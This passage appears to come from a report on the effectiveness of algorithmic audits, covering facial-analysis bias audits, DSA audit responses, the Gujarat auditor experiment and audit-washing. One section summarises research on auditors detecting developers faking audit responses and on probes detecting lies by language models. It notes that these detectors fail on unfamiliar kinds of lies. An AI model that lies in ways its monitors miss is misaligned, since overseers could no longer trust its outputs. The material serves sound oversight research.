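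Amazon later became a better test case, because the 2019 follow-up had now named it too. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Amazon and Microsoft again, along with Clarifai, a company that no public audit of this task had covered. They used 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities and also asked the software to estimate age, accepting answers within eight years. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups for which each product did best and worst:

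| Company | Named in an earlier audit | Gap in classifying sex | Gap in estimating age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 | 11.2 |

With 400 photos in each group, Microsoft's gap in classifying sex amounts to one photo and Amazon's to two. Amazon's gap was 31 points in August 2018, although on different photos. This is about as close as the face-analysis studies come to a repeated experiment. Amazon did badly before researchers named it and well afterward, while the newly tested company still had a large gap.

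Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. The results for age fit this suggestion but can't confirm it, because nobody had measured the age gaps earlier, so they might also have been shrinking. Clarifai's age gap was smaller, but it got only 55% of ages right overall, compared with Microsoft's 74%.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Two-Face* (2021) reports no disparity in how Microsoft's software classified sex in unaltered photos. For age, the disparity was 18 points in one set of photos and less than one point in another. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) covers the simpler task of finding a face in a degraded picture. It reports an average error score of 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin.

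In 2019, a larger study by the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photos show the same person. The algorithms wrongly matched photos of different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Such a mistake could let a stranger into somebody's account, so it probably matters more than a wrong guess about a person's sex.

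All these measurements are at least five years old, so they are useful for understanding how companies respond to criticism but not for judging the software on sale now. They also did not measure what happened to the people the software was used on. Raji and colleagues point out that software that sorts people into men and women can harm transgender people even when its error rate is low.

### Audits that ended a system

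*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 systems that organisations had abandoned or that critics had urged them to abandon. By the time of the study, organisations had stopped using 24 of them. Large outside audits were highly effective where critics could carry them out, and many organisations cited the Gender Shades audit when they banned or suspended facial recognition.

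However, audits seldom changed AI systems without press coverage, public protest, a politician's interest or a court case. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published an investigation. Within two weeks, the department decided to stop using the software. Court cases took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

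The figure of 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases for variety and for the amount of public information about them, which probably favours famous campaigns. They also counted a system as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. For example, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, but the company changed its name to Geolitica a month later and kept other customers.

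The study does include some outcomes for people, and most are discouraging. Owners rarely reviewed the decisions that an abandoned system had already made. Rejected job applicants, for example, were not reconsidered. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care its algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others got nothing. Britain was an exception. After protests in 2020, exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' grades.

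*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared kinds of auditor, using 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examples from journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. Journalists had the most visible effect. Their investigations led to the end of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients, and contributed to a settlement that stopped Facebook using one of its advertising tools for housing. Campaign groups also won court cases and bans. The effects of audits by academics and consultants were often unclear.

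Birhane and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how specific an audit is. Journalists usually name a company and a harm, and campaign groups also make a demand. Many academic papers only report measurements. Among academic audits of products and models, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability.

This comparison favours auditors who publish. Consultants often work under confidentiality, so one might persuade a client to fix a hiring tool without outsiders knowing. The journalism examples also came from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in the field. Still, outsiders can see the effects of consultants' audits least often, which is a problem for mandatory audits because these laws rely on similar auditors, hired and paid by the company.

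### What Google promised after its second EU audit

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish their responses to auditors' recommendations, so outsiders can see at least what a company has promised. The implementation report that Google published in 2025 covers YouTube, Search, Maps, Play and Shopping. It has 12 entries, ten on articles of the law and two on the hate speech code. Sorted by the four levels, they look like this:

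| What Google promised to change | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6 | Translate terms of service; explain risk scores more fully |
| Documents and internal controls | 1 | Record reasons for risk scores; consider better tracking of when safeguards are due |
| Internal controls | 3 | Update staff guidance; give priority to reports from trusted flaggers |
| What users can do on the service | 2 | Restore a reporting button on Google Play; consider extending YouTube's reporting menu |
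| Outcomes for people | 0 | None |

The clearest change to a product came in June 2025, when Google restored an option for reporting illegal e-books and audiobooks in the Play Store app on Android. Google had switched it off by mistake, leaving some users without it for about five months. The fix was useful, but those users could have reported the material in other ways, and the option has little to do with AI.

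No entry changes what YouTube recommends or how Search ranks its results. Google is not solely responsible for that, because its auditor, EY, didn't ask for any such change. EY concluded that all five services had met their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and mainly wanted better records of how Google had scored those risks. It also recommended rewording three statements about risks to children and other users, and Google went back to the wording it had used in 2023.

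The list leaves out faults that Google had already fixed. EY reached 21 negative conclusions on the 352 obligations it examined, and Google says it has since dealt with 18 of them. It fixed 11 before the audit ended, nine of which dated from the first year's audit. Those nine are fairly good evidence that an annual audit can get a company to repair specific faults. But the only evidence for some of the other repairs is Google's own account, including YouTube's new procedure for trusted flaggers, which EY didn't test.

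Google is only one company, and others have been less cooperative. X refused its first auditor's recommendations on systemic risk.

Isolating the effect of the audits on the algorithms would take a different kind of study. Researchers could run the same test accounts inside and outside the EU, but the comparison would miss any change a company made everywhere. The Act also introduced risk assessments, investigations and fines at around the same time as audits, so if YouTube became safer, any of them could be the cause.

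The effect of New York's Local Law 144 is similarly hard to measure. Researchers could compare hiring there with hiring in other cities before and after July 2023, but vendors sell the same tools across the country, and few outsiders know which employers use them. The main studies of the law counted the audits, read them or interviewed the people who did them, so these studies can't show whether any group of applicants got more interviews because of the law.

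### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, as a platform does under the Digital Services Act. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit, and chose half at random for a two-year trial with new rules:

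1. The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A technical agency went back unannounced to repeat some of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

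The other factories kept the old system, and it was working very badly. Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the same agency re-check some of those factories too, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

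Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked for both groups of factories at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution fell too. When Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at all the factories about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the trial group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

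The experiment can't show which of the four rules mattered most, because the factories got all four at once. Other evidence from the trial suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI audits, since a platform's auditor has the same reason to keep its client happy. Gujarat already had some of the safeguards that AI laws rely on. An audit firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, compared with ten in the EU, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. Those rules hadn't stopped the false readings, which suggests that rotation alone may not keep platform auditors honest.

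New York City could easily adopt the practice of re-checking audits. An impact ratio is a calculation, so the city could request the data behind one in five bias audits and have someone else repeat the calculation. When the state comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies the city had reviewed, they found far more potential problems than the city had, which suggests that re-checks would be worth the effort.

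Other parts of the Gujarat experiment would be harder to transfer to AI. A factory's emissions have a legal limit and a unit of measurement, but a platform's duty to reduce risks to teenagers has neither, so a second auditor might disagree with the first only because they read the law differently. A recommender system may also change before the second auditor arrives. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of competent auditors, which Gujarat had but frontier AI doesn't have yet.

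The effect of honest audits also depends on whether regulators can penalize bad results. Factories in Gujarat could expect penalties once their pollution readings became reliable. In New York, an employer with a terrible but accurate impact ratio does not violate the audit law, so more honest audits there might not change the tools.

### What auditors need to find a fault

Even an honest auditor can't get a company to fix a problem that the audit missed. Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions and using more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks and varied each resource in turn.

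In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, much as a bias audit does. The researchers built 1,650 small models for this task. Seeing inside the model reduced the auditor's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, with predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking 100 questions instead of 4 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use the answers. The small benefit of seeing inside makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

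The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the auditor on how reliably it ranked faked responses as more suspicious than real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the model's final yes or no stayed at about 0.5, however many questions it asked. Each additional kind of access to the model's internals helped, except access to the middle layer, and together they raised the average score by about 0.19.

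In the third task, the auditor had to detect lies told by four large language models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's internal layers. With access to one layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000, and access to more layers added little.

The lie detectors were much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Even with full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the training examples, the models lied because the researchers had instructed them to. A model that lies for another reason may look different inside, and an auditor with an excellent score on the training examples could easily miss the lie.

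The models in the fairness and cheating tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial hiring tool. Other auditing methods might also do better with the same resources. The general pattern is still useful to legislators. A bias auditor in New York needs complete applicant data much more than access to the vendor's code, while an auditor who must consider whether an AI developer is faking its evidence needs access to the model's internals.

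### Audit-washing

Critics call it *audit-washing* when a company uses a weak audit to make a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. The term is modelled on *ethics washing*. An audit can be more persuasive than a code of ethics because an outsider has signed it.

HireVue, whose hiring tools appear in several of New York's published audits, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA and set the scope itself. Birhane and colleagues report that critics found the audit too general to support any specific demand and accused HireVue of misrepresenting it. HireVue said it would stop analysing applicants' faces only after the privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, so the complaint seems more likely than the audit to be the cause.

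A weak audit can do more harm than having none if it makes people stop looking for problems. By 2020, some US bills and their supporting memos proposed using tests like Gender Shades to decide whether facial recognition was fit for sale or use. Raji and colleagues warned against this, even though some of them had worked on the original study and its follow-up. Microsoft's product would have passed a test on sex in October 2019 and failed one on age. A certificate based on the test on sex would have given a police force very little evidence about whether the software could recognise a suspect.

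Defenders of weak audits reply that such audits are a first step. A company that has to be audited starts keeping records, and auditors learn the work by doing it. Google's nine repairs support this argument. So do studies cited by Raji and colleagues, which found that tax audits in Australia and Malaysia led companies to pay more tax by inspecting how they prepared their accounts. Audits of documents and controls may therefore be worth having even if they never test an algorithm directly.

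The evidence from Gujarat supports both sides. The experiment would have been much harder without an existing audit system that had trained auditors, a standard report and a regulator that could close a factory. But that system had been running for more than a decade without improving. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.
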